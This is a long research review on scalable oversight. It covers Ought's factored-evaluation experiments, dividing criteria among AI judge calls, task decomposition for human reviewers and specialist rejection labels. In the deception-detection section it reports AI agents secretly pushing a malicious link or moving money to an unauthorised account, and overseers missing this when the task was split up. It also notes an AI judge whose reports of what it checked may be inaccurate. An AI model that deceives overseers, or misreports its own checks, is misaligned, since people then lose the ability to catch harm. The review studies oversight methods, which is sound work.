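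The judge could ask the experts up to six questions before choosing. Each question started a new round, in which both experts answered and a different judge decided which answer was honest, again asking questions if necessary. This continued until the judges in the last rounds could choose without asking anything.

By October 2019, more than 60 people were together working over 150 hours a week on these experiments, and Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. In the most extreme case, 22 participants completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the top-level question. Ought then let the two experts agree on one branch of the tree of subquestions to dispute and concede the rest, which made the game similar to debate.

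Ought had also hoped that participants would discover good strategies by playing, but they mostly found tricks that suited album reviews. Some of the more general ideas came from Ought's staff and collaborators. In one, the judge always asks the experts how to choose between their answers, then follows the procedure they give. None of these ideas was enough by itself. Even skilled participants made careless mistakes, so Ought began giving the same piece to several people and combining their answers.

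### Claims about film reviews

The last of these experiments dropped the questioning. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), William Saunders and colleagues at Ought had the experts write a complete argument, then showed each judge a single step of it.

An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then built a claim tree, an argument for the claim made up of smaller claims and quotations from the review. A second expert added rebuttal quotes, passages from the review meant to undermine each step, but could not add any explanation.

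Each claim had three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotes for and against. Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average.

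Ought combined the estimates in two stages. At least four people judged each step, and Ought scored the step at a chosen percentile of their estimates. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, accepting a claim only if every step scored above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a hypothetical claim whose four steps scored 85%, 80%, 75% and 20% would be rejected because of the last step. The rule makes sense if accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one, as Ought believed it was.

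The analysis covered 2,722 judgements across 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. In the table below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims that they classified correctly.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
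|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (claim only) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 (claim and quotes) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 (claim, subclaims and quotes) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The counts for the first two rows add up to 51 trees instead of 49. Ought built 51 trees and excluded two because some of their steps had too few judgements, but it seems to have counted those two in these rows. The difference is too small to matter.

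Much more importantly, Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the judgements. For each depth, it picked the pair that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. The top row shows how much this can inflate the results. Judges at depth 0 had nothing to base their judgements on, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. With a suitable percentile and threshold, they still achieved perfect precision by accepting only two claims.

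The settings for depth 2 were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight judgements per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest judgement, so a single sceptical judge could reject the whole claim. When Ought tried other settings at the same depth, accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim unread. With the median judgement and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 55% and precision fell to 60%.

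The table does not show that a deeper tree is better, either. The results for depths 1 and 2 differ by a few claims, and Ought said it could not tell whether the difference was real. Some judges at depth 2 had also seen more text.

Judges who saw only one step of an argument could still sometimes recognise a bad one. Ought found nine trees for false claims, but only one for a true claim, that contained a step for which the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates was below 25%. But judges disagreed widely about the same step, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims, which helps to explain why the best settings relied on the most sceptical judge.

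### How a fair quotation misleads

Ought then looked at the mistakes, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. At those settings the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

One false claim, in simplified form, was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two accurate quotations from Ebert's review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these will reasonably take "kids" and "brats" to mean teenagers, but Ebert was insulting immature people in their twenties. Elsewhere the review mentions, for example, that one of them is a college graduate.

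As Ought described the pattern, a claim like this is more than 60% likely to be true given the quotations alone, but less than 10% likely given the full review as well. A judge who sees only the quotations and answers 60% has reasoned correctly from that evidence, so using more judges or more careful ones would not help.

The rebuttal was supposed to prevent this, but a rebutter could quote only 200 characters, and the details that reveal the activists' ages were scattered through a review that could run to 5,000. A rebutter allowed to write "one of them has finished college", with a quotation as proof, could probably have settled the matter. Ought proposed allowing such rebuttals but never tested them.

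The restriction to quotes was even more harmful when the problem was a lack of evidence. Another expert claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics were the reason for the excitement. In fact, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. A rebutter had no way to show the missing connection with a quote. Overlooked gaps of this kind contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances.

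Many of the wrongly rejected claims, by contrast, had supporting evidence that was spread too thinly to quote. One review described a decent woman's small humiliations, such as a stranger in a bar spoiling the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence does. Ought expected larger trees to help with this. The experts had also made mistakes in eight of the 12 cases, such as writing an ambiguous claim, so not all of these failures are evidence against dividing the evaluation.

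Explanations may not be enough to help a judge who has too little context. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested judges hired through the freelancing site Upwork, keeping the better half of 32 candidates for the main experiment. They answered questions about a passage under a time limit, using short extracts from it. Some also read arguments for both possible answers, followed by counter-arguments. Earlier work had found that the extracts helped, but this experiment found that adding the arguments did not. Unlike Ought's judges, these judges could consult the passage, so the result does not rule out Ought's proposed remedy, but it makes the remedy look less promising.

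Ought listed several other weaknesses in its experiment. Its employees wrote the claims and knew what the experiment was for. Ought had also told them to choose claims that suited a tree of depth 2. Some participants judged more than one step of the same tree, which could have given them context they were not supposed to have. Ought tried to avoid this and discarded the judgements of people who said it had affected them.

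### After the experiments

The January 2020 report anticipated work with deeper trees and whole collections of books. But Ought had already finished its experiments on factored evaluation at the end of 2019 (Ought, 2020), and it turned to building Elicit, a tool for making forecasts. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still listed factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate among the ways to train AI beyond human performance, but called them "yet unproven".

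Elicit then became an assistant for reading scientific papers. In August 2022 Ought described Elicit's design as an implementation of factored cognition, with language models doing the small pieces that people had done in Mosaic. For example, Ought imagined determining whether a trial was double-blind by breaking the question into smaller ones, such as whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo. When asked whether anyone else was still researching factored cognition, Ought's staff could name a few interested people at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind. Elicit has since become an independent company. Its popularity is little evidence on the original question, because people can find a tool useful even if its answers aren't reliable enough for oversight.

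*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) lists lost context as one way that splitting a task can introduce new failures, and Shi and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which tasks can usefully be split. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that a small piece can itself be a matter of judgement. Someone deciding whether an AI agent is scheming might delegate the question of how much one experiment matters, and human experts could disagree about that too. Splitting is still worthwhile if people judge each piece more accurately than they would judge the whole, but it is unknown how often this is true of AI safety research.

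Ought's experiments are weaker evidence about trained specialists than the word "expert" suggests, because the experts were people who had read a text that the judges had not. Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* explains that this was deliberate. Withholding an article about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp, is an easy way to make one person know more than another. Ought planned to widen the gap in stages, first with whole books and eventually with experts whose knowledge a judge could not acquire in a reasonable time. It never reported an experiment with such experts.

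Specialists would know things that the film-review judges didn't, and might disagree less with each other about what counts as good evidence. A statistician who reads one section of a trial report knows what it should contain and can notice what is missing, the task on which Ought's judges did worst. But if the section says that few patients dropped out, and a table twenty pages later shows that most did, a statistician who never sees the table is no more likely than anyone else to find out.

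## Dividing by criterion or subtask: small portions of one AI output

A statistician who reads only one section of a trial report cannot know whether a table elsewhere contradicts it. One remedy is to divide the review by criterion, showing every reviewer the whole report but asking each to judge only a few points. The reviewer who judges whether the dropout data are complete can then look anywhere in the report for the answer.

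A split by subtask instead breaks the question into smaller ones, as in the trees of delegated questions. A person or another model has to come up with new smaller questions for each case.

Splitting by subtask can lose context in two ways. A reviewer may not see material that matters for the subtask, as happened to Ought's judges of film reviews. Or the subtasks may leave out part of the original question, so the verdict can be wrong even if every answer is correct. A list of criteria can also be incomplete, but its writers know what the whole judgement is for and can improve the list from one case to the next.

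### Decision load

Splitting by criterion only makes sense if reviewers judge worse when they have to give many verdicts at once. Decision load is the number of separate verdicts a reviewer must give in one sitting, or a model in one call (a single request and its response). Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) measured its effect on AI reviewers in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*. "Sharding" is their term for dividing a list of criteria among separate calls. The reviewers were all versions of Anthropic's model Claude, and the study measured how closely they agreed with human experts who had graded the same work earlier.

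Dividing a list among ten calls also spends about ten times as much computation, which could explain any improvement. The study therefore compared three arrangements. With 100 criteria, they would be:

- one call that judges all 100 criteria on an ordinary budget
- one call that judges all 100 criteria on ten times that budget
- ten calls that judge ten criteria each, on an ordinary budget per call

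The ten calls together have the same total budget as the single large call, and the same budget per criterion. The only difference is how many verdicts each call has to give.

The token budgets were matched less closely when the models graded documents. With 116 criteria, the single large call was limited to 8,000 output tokens, while each of the 116 separate calls was allowed up to 1,500. The separate calls probably used little of that allowance, because they only had to return a yes or no.

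Akinwande and colleagues measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of criteria on which the two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes a criterion. The correction for chance matters because raw agreement can be misleadingly high. If experts pass 90% of the criteria, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

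*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a typical result, in which an AI judge and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 items, with a kappa of 0.76. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement, and that the judge covered roughly three quarters of the distance from there to perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.76 counts as "substantial" on a widely used scale.

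### One judge and 116 criteria

The main test used PaperBench, a benchmark of attempts to replicate AI research. Experts had graded one attempt on 116 criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 judged samples of those criteria, with the submission included in every call. The table shows its agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

| Criteria to judge | One call | One call, larger budget | One criterion per call |
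|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 32 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 116 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

With all 116 criteria, kappa was 0.789 for the divided judgement, 0.604 for the single call, and 0.598 for the single call with the larger budget. The larger budget helped with short lists but not with the longest one. However, the ordinary single call was hardly worse with 116 criteria than with eight. The table is therefore stronger evidence that separate calls improve agreement than that each additional criterion reduces it.

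The decline was clearer in legal work. Opus 4.8 checked legal documents against professional criteria, with the full source contract in every call. Its agreement with lawyers' grades (kappa) was 0.672 when it judged four criteria at a time and 0.538 when it judged 20. Dividing the full list into groups of four gave a kappa of 0.655, compared with 0.628 for a single call with the larger budget. This small gain comes from only 13 legal tasks.

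Division can also improve a judge and still leave it unreliable. On another PaperBench submission, with 174 criteria, the smaller model Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.046 in a single call and 0.165 with one criterion per call, which is still only a little better than chance.

The kind of mistake also matters. In a separate check of Sonnet 4.6 on three submissions, the overloaded judge passed at most 3% of the criteria that experts had failed, but it rejected 29%, 74% and 88% of the criteria that experts considered met. Rejecting good work is safer than approving bad work, but developers may stop listening to a reviewer that rejects most good work.

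The judge also had to report which criteria it had checked. On the submission with 174 criteria, it reported checking 16% of them, which would explain the bad verdicts. But on the submission with 116 criteria, it reported checking every one, so either skipped criteria are not the whole explanation or its reports are inaccurate.

Dividing the criteria also made the judges harder to manipulate in many of the tests, though not against every kind of attempt.

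### How large should a group be?

Sonnet 4.6 judged the 116-criterion submission better with criteria in groups of 32 than with one criterion per call. Its kappa was 0.860 with groups of 32, 0.734 with one criterion per call and 0.697 with everything in one call. The groups of 32 also used only about 50,000 tokens of input, compared with nearly 1.2 million for one criterion per call, because every call has to include the submission again. The kappa figures vary from run to run, and in another comparison on the same submission, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.553 with everything in one call.

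Akinwande and colleagues explain the benefit of division with a simple model of attention. If a call gives n verdicts on a budget b, the chance that it catches a particular failure k is

ρₖ × g(b/n) × h(n)

The first factor, ρₖ, is the chance that the evidence could expose the failure. The second, g, rises with the budget per verdict. The third, h, stays near 1 until the number of verdicts exceeds what the judge can handle, and then falls. A larger budget raises g but does not change h, so adding computation cannot fully replace dividing the work.

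They tested this on lists of two-digit multiplications, half of them wrong, with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the models, as the judge. With 64 tokens per multiplication, the judge's kappa was 0.819 for eight multiplications per call, 0.634 for 16 and 0.488 for 32. The formula accounted for 91% of the variation across the twelve combinations of load and budget included in the analysis, but they fitted seven factors to those twelve numbers, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

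The formula also implies that fewer verdicts per call are never worse, so it fails to predict the success of groups of 32. One reason may be that it covers only the failures a judge catches, not false alarms. The arithmetic test left out calls with only four multiplications because the judge overthought them and raised false alarms. Something similar may happen when a judge checks a whole submission against a single criterion.

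Models can get some of the benefit of division in a single call. When Haiku had a larger budget and an instruction to work through the multiplications one at a time, it made no mistakes even with 64 of them in one call. On the legal tasks, Sonnet 4.6 did as well in a single call as in divided calls if it first filled in a table with a supporting quotation for each criterion. But the table stopped helping on long lists. With 116 criteria, Opus 4.8 scored 0.570 in a single call with the table, 0.619 in a plain single call and 0.743 when the criteria were divided into groups of four.

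Division can also make up for a weaker judge, which is useful if the overseer is less capable than the model it oversees. On the 116-criterion submission, Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.75 with divided criteria. The stronger Opus 4.6 reached 0.68 in one call and needed the larger budget to match Sonnet.

### Where dividing the list did nothing

Division did not help when Opus 4.8 reviewed proposed changes to code. The researchers put up to 64 unrelated changes into one call, and the model became slightly better at telling correct changes from faulty ones as the number grew. Splitting the same 64 among four calls made the model slightly worse at this. It could judge each change by reading it, without understanding the other 63.

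Checking simple facts gave a similar result. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 compared statements from short biographies with the subject's Wikipedia article, 10 or 30 at a time. Agreement with human labels was a little lower for the longer lists, but the gap was about as large when the models judged the statements in groups of four, so decision load was not the cause.

The third case is the medical checklist RoB 2. Human experts had answered its 22 signalling questions for a collection of trials in children. Haiku's kappa rose from 0.340 when it answered all the questions at once to 0.416 when it answered one per call. Division made no clear difference for the stronger models. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.470 undivided and between 0.435 and 0.467 divided. In one comparison, Opus 4.8 scored about 0.05 lower with divided questions than in a single call with the larger budget. A strong model can apparently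 handle 22 questions together.

The same trials also show why it helps to give every reviewer the full report. The human assessors cited a single supporting paragraph for only 13% of their answers and drew on the whole study for the rest. A reviewer who received one paragraph per question would usually have had too little information.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes another study from the same year, on essay scoring and instruction following. Using a separate call for each criterion also tended to bring AI judges closer to human judges in that study, while more complex lists of criteria reduced their agreement.

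None of these results show whether dividing the criteria would help human reviewers. The programmers in He and colleagues' study commented on a smaller share of the code as their workload grew, but nobody divided the criteria among them. Dividing the criteria would also add reading time. The median contract in the legal test was 34,000 tokens long, or roughly 25,000 words. If five lawyers took four criteria each, all five would have to read the contract, and they would spend more time reading than giving verdicts. It is therefore probably best to give each person more criteria than the number at which their judgement starts to suffer.

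### From criteria to subtasks

Akinwande and colleagues also tried splitting the criteria. A model turned each criterion into two to four smaller checks, judges answered each check with access to the whole document, and another model call converted the answers into a verdict without rereading the document. For Sonnet 4.6 on the 116-criterion submission, this raised kappa from 0.738 to 0.857. But it lowered agreement in seven of the eleven combinations of model and material, including all the legal and medical ones.

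The judges of the smaller checks could see all the evidence, so missing documents do not explain the loss. On the medical questions, part of the problem was that the models answered "no information" less often than before, although experts often consider that the right answer. Sonnet's share of such answers fell from 19% to 14%. The smaller checks may each have a plausible answer even when the report does not settle the original question.

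Earlier research had given some reason for optimism about subtasks. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that breaking a question into subquestions can make a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning it better reflects how the model reached its answer. This would help an overseer who reads the reasoning, but the subquestions could still be the wrong ones.

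### Lay people and subtasks

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu and colleagues tested whether people judge better when a model breaks up the question. GPT-5-mini divided each question into subtasks, answered them and gave each answer a confidence score. People had to answer any subtask that scored below 0.8 and could correct the other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final one.

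The 59 participants in this part of the study were lay people recruited through the site Prolific. They worked on questions the model had been least confident about. On average, the model produced about nine subtasks per question and passed fewer than two to a person. The table gives the number of correct majority-vote answers on the 122 questions the researchers kept for the final test.

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | People with subtasks | AI alone |
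|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and linking facts (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Understanding long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

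Overall, people gave fewer correct answers with subtasks than without them. The numbers for each type are too small for precise comparisons, but Xu and colleagues also read the subtasks to see what had gone right and wrong.

The fact-finding questions are the most promising. For example, to find out who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born, someone can look up the year and then the election. Each step makes sense without the other, and the model often had low confidence in individual steps, so it passed nearly half of them to people. On these questions, people given subtasks did better than people alone or the model alone.

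The gain on long stories is weaker evidence about human oversight. The model passed only 0.5% of those subtasks to people, and the final score was the same as the model's own. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks directed attention to the relevant passages, but a person could have gained just as much by accepting the model's answers.

The only success on the science questions was a chemistry problem with a fixed sequence of steps. The others required several kinds of expert knowledge at once, such as interpreting a molecule's spectrum while working out its symmetry. For some of them, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, passed nothing to a person and still got the final answer wrong. The unaided score of six out of 12 may also be too high, because the correct option always came first and people chose the first option unusually often. Xu and colleagues did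 not test any specialists, who might have done better with the same subtasks.

### How the question disappeared

Deception detection is the task closest to what safety researchers want from oversight. Participants read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's actions and decided whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. The subtask method gave no correct answers out of 17, whereas random guessing would have given eight or nine.

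In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds, choosing ground cover and keeping cats away. None of them was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and checking payments. It answered them all itself with high confidence, and a person could have checked every answer and found nothing wrong.

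A score of zero on yes-or-no questions therefore probably means that the final answers did not address the question, not that the AI fooled people every time. The rule for involving people made this worse because it depended on the model's confidence in each subtask, and a model can be confident and correct about a subtask, such as how to remove weeds, that does not help answer the question. On the deception tasks as a whole, the model's confidence also did not predict whether its verdicts were right.

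The paper is inconsistent about this result. Its introduction lists a change of 0 percentage points on deception, which would mean the subtasks made no difference. But its appendix gives an accuracy of 0%, down from nine correct answers out of 17 when people worked alone.

The paper by Xu and colleagues is also inconsistent about what the participants saw. When discussing over-reliance, they write that people answered the subtasks without seeing the model's answers. But they describe an interface that shows the model's proposed answer next to each subtask. If that description is right, the experiment does not show how people judge subtasks independently.

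Xu and colleagues propose telling the model to write subtasks about the evaluation itself, such as whether the assistant's behaviour in each part of the conversation fits its stated goal. Alternatively, they suggest dropping subtasks for deception and showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. They would also limit the number of subtasks to five or six and require the model to include the step that decides the answer. In some of the logic puzzles, the model had translated every statement into symbols but left out the step of solving the puzzle.

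### Reviewing answers that the model has already filled in

Shi and colleagues adopted part of this advice in their larger study, with 416 lay participants, also from Prolific. The model, this time Gemini 3 Flash, had to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask served it. It could divide unresolved subtasks again, and the person reviewed the final answer.

The complete failure on deception did not recur. On one set of records of AI agents, some of which had secretly carried out a harmful task, majority votes were right about 61% of the time without help and 72% with subtasks. On a set of possibly deceptive messages, accuracy barely changed, from 47% to 48%. The two studies used different models and questions, so the new instructions may not explain the improvement, but the results suggest that losing the question is avoidable.

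Over-reliance on the model was harder to avoid. With subtasks, people's accuracy was about 14 points lower on the questions that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone. Their overall accuracy was still two points higher, because it rose by 11.5 points on the questions Gemini got right, which made up about 63% of the total.

The smaller group matters more to an overseer. People working alone corrected a mistake by Gemini on about 13 of every 100 questions, compared with about eight when they used subtasks. The same pattern appeared in a test where people decided whether a household robot should carry out a plan. They judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly on their own and 84.9% with subtasks, although they were better at recognising safe plans with subtasks.

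Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the participants may explain some of the change. But over-reliance is a plausible explanation, because records of what people saw show that the model had filled in every subtask in 86.5% of sessions on cultural knowledge questions.

In one example, people chose the better of two AI replies to a user who worried that streaming had changed the art of writing. All three unaided participants chose the reply that the user had preferred. With subtasks, all three chose the other one. Gemini had filled in subtask answers that favoured that reply, including an answer to "Which option is better overall?", which repeats the whole question. The answer counted as right was one user's preference, and participants did not see the earlier conversation, so the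 example is better evidence that the subtasks influenced participants than that participants chose wrongly.

Pre-filled answers can mislead people even when the model alone would have reached the right answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain singer-songwriter and 60 years after a certain producer. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the three participants saw only subtasks, some with answers and some blank. Each participant started from a different pre-filled fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

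A possible remedy is to give reviewers evidence without a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check facts in AI outputs with different kinds of help. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and evidence. For subtasks, this would mean leaving every answer blank and attaching the relevant material. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this kind of assistance, particularly on questions where the model is confident and wrong, because a system that involves people only when the model is unsure would never send them those questions.

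## Dividing by field: specialists who can only say what is wrong

None of these studies of subtasks tested specialists, such as a cardiologist who can only rule out a heart problem. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of judgement a complementary label, meaning one that marks an answer as wrong without identifying the right one.

In October 2025, Ren Yin, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama proposed a way to measure an AI model's accuracy with such labels, in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*. Every specialist sees the whole question, and the scheme divides the possible answers among them:

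1. Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field.
2. The organiser picks one of the K specialists at random, whatever the question looks like.
3. That specialist says only whether the answer lies in their field.
4. A yes gives an ordinary label. A no gives a complementary label, which rules out that specialist's answer.

Suppose a hospital has 400 patients, each with a disease of the heart, lungs, nerves or digestive system, and one specialist in each of these four fields. If the specialists make no mistakes, the hospital will collect about 100 yeses and 300 noes. It can then compare these with the model's answers, which the specialists don't need to see.

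### Estimating accuracy from rejections

Let A be the model's accuracy, and let q be the share of rejections in which the model avoided the rejected answer. When the model is right, it always avoids the rejected answer. When it is wrong, it has given one of K − 1 wrong answers, and the random choice of specialist makes each of these equally likely to be the rejected one. The model therefore gives the rejected answer in this share of cases:

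1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Rearranging gives the estimate:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers and q = 0.9, the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The model gave the rejected answer in 10% of cases, but a randomly chosen specialist exposes a wrong answer only one time in three, so the estimated error rate is three times as high, or 30%. Mistaking q for accuracy would give an error rate of only 10%.

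The model's errors do not need to be spread evenly across the fields. If it diagnoses a heart problem whenever it is unsure, choosing the specialist at random still exposes a third of those errors. Ishida and colleagues had already derived a more general version of the formula in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018), which also suggested picking an answer at random and asking a worker whether it is correct.

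The estimate is correct on average but varies more from sample to sample than one based on ordinary labels. With nₒ ordinary labels, the variance is A(1 − A)/nₒ. With n_c complementary labels, it is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n_c. Setting the two equal gives the number of rejections needed for the same precision:

n_c = (1 + (K − 2)/A) nₒ

With 4 fields and an accuracy of 70%, about 386 rejections match 100 ordinary labels. The number of rejections needed rises steeply when there are many fields and the model is often wrong. With 16 fields and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 7,100 rejections to match 100 ordinary labels.

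The procedure produces both kinds of label, and Yin and colleagues combine them. Their simpler method averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. In the hospital example, the 100 yeses alone would give a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and the 300 noes alone about 5.2. The best weights are 56% for the yeses and 44% for the noes. If the yeses gave an estimate of 74% accuracy and the noes 68%, the combined estimate would be about 71%, with a standard error of 3.4 points, the same as 178 ordinary labels would give. The other method finds the accuracy that makes all the observed results most likely. In practice, the two methods give almost the same answer.

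### Tests with simulated specialists

Yin and colleagues simulated all the specialists in their experiments, because collecting judgements on tasks beyond any single expert would have cost too much. They took questions with known answers and generated the rejections from those answers, so the simulated specialists never made a mistake.

In the first tests, small OpenAI models answered four sets of multiple-choice questions. The table compares the models' accuracy on all the known answers with three estimates, each averaged over three runs. The first two estimates use 300 labels, or 120 for GPQA. The third combines the ordinary labels with K − 1 times as many rejections. The figure after each ± is the average standard deviation within a run.

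| Questions | K | Accuracy on all known answers | Ordinary labels | Same number of rejections | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |
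| MATH, with written reasoning | 5 | 83.9% | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 |

The combined estimate was within one point of the full result on every test except GPQA, where it was almost six points too high. Yin and colleagues attribute the instability to the small number of questions on GPQA. These tests mostly confirm the algebra, because the estimate has to be correct on average if a program picks each rejected answer at random from the wrong ones.

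Two further tests used answers that resemble professional fields. In the finance test, a model read Japanese companies' annual reports and named each company's industry. The data came from *EDINET-Bench* (2025), which merged 33 official industries into 16 and sampled about 35 companies from each. The test set contained 496 reports. In the medical test, the model sorted research abstracts into five disease categories, using data that Schopf, Braun and Matthes prepared for *Evaluating Unsupervised Text Classification* (2022).

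Rejections added little in finance. Judging by the reported standard deviations, the original test compared 31 ordinary labels with 465 rejections. The ordinary labels gave an accuracy of 19.4%, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and the rejections gave 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points. Combining them only reduced the standard deviation to 6.5 points. An extended set of 3,269 reports gave a combined estimate of 22.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

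The medical test went better because it had only five categories and the model was right more often. The estimated accuracy was 70.4% from ordinary labels (standard deviation 1.0 points), 68.8% from rejections (1.1 points) and 69.7% from the two combined (0.7 points). The published results for both tests omit the model's accuracy on all the known answers, so readers can see how much the estimates vary but not how close they are to the true accuracy.

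Neither test involved a task too hard for one person. Someone with a general medical education could probably sort most of the abstracts alone. The model also only had to name the right field, so a correct answer of "cardiovascular disease" would not show that it could diagnose the patient.

### Designing agents with rejections

Developers could also use rejections to improve a system. Yin and colleagues tried this with ADAS and AFlow, two programs in which a language model designs workflows for answering questions, tests them and builds on the better ones. The programs normally score a workflow by how many of its answers match the known ones. The researchers instead scored workflows by rejections, using 120 questions each for mathematics and medical abstracts and 88 for GPQA. They then tested the best workflows on separate questions.

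ADAS and AFlow both found workflows that beat seven designed by hand. On medical abstracts, the best ADAS workflow listed the medical principles in the abstract, then passed the list to a separate classifier. AFlow's best workflow wrote a review of the abstract, produced several candidate answers and chose the most consistent one. The comparison was with fixed workflows, not with the same search guided by known answers, so it does not show how much the weaker labels reduced performance.

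The researchers ran each search with two scores, the raw share q and the accuracy calculated from it, and reported the better result. The choice of score sometimes changed ADAS's results considerably. Its accuracy on GPQA was 47.2% with q and 42.4% with the calculated score, while on medical abstracts it was 61.6% with q and 67.8% with the calculated score. AFlow's results differed by less than half a point.

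Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger variance of the calculated accuracy. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the two scores always rank workflows in the same order on the same set of rejections. The rest must come from how the search uses the scores, or from chance. With one rejection for each of 88 questions and a true accuracy of 47%, the calculated accuracy has a standard error of about 12 points, so a search could easily select a worse workflow by chance.

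### When specialists make mistakes

Real specialists will sometimes reject a case that belongs to their field. Suppose that 5% of the rejections in the first example are mistaken, and that these mistakes are as common when the model is right as when it is wrong. In the other 95% of cases, the model still avoids the rejected answer 90% of the time. In the mistaken 5%, the rejected answer is the right one, and the model avoids it only when the model is wrong, which is 30% of the time. The observed share is then:

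q = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87

The estimate becomes 3 × 0.87 − 2 = 0.61, although the model's true accuracy is still 0.70. More labels would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

In general, if a share e of the rejections is mistaken in this way, the estimate is too low by e(KA − 1). *CLImage* (2023), by Wang, Mai and colleagues, gives an idea of how large e can be for lay people. Paid online workers looked at images and picked one wrong label out of four. Between 2.80% and 5.19% of their choices were mistaken, depending on the set of images, with a rate of 3.93% for a set with ten classes. At that rate, with ten possible answers, a model with a true accuracy of 70% would get an estimate of 46%.

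Such low error rates can sound more impressive than they are. Most labels are wrong for any image, so with ten classes, a worker who rejected a label at random would be mistaken only 10% of the time. Specialists have the same advantage, because most of them will be reviewing a case outside their field. With four fields, specialists could fail to recognise about 16% of the cases in their own field, and only 5% of their rejections would be mistaken.

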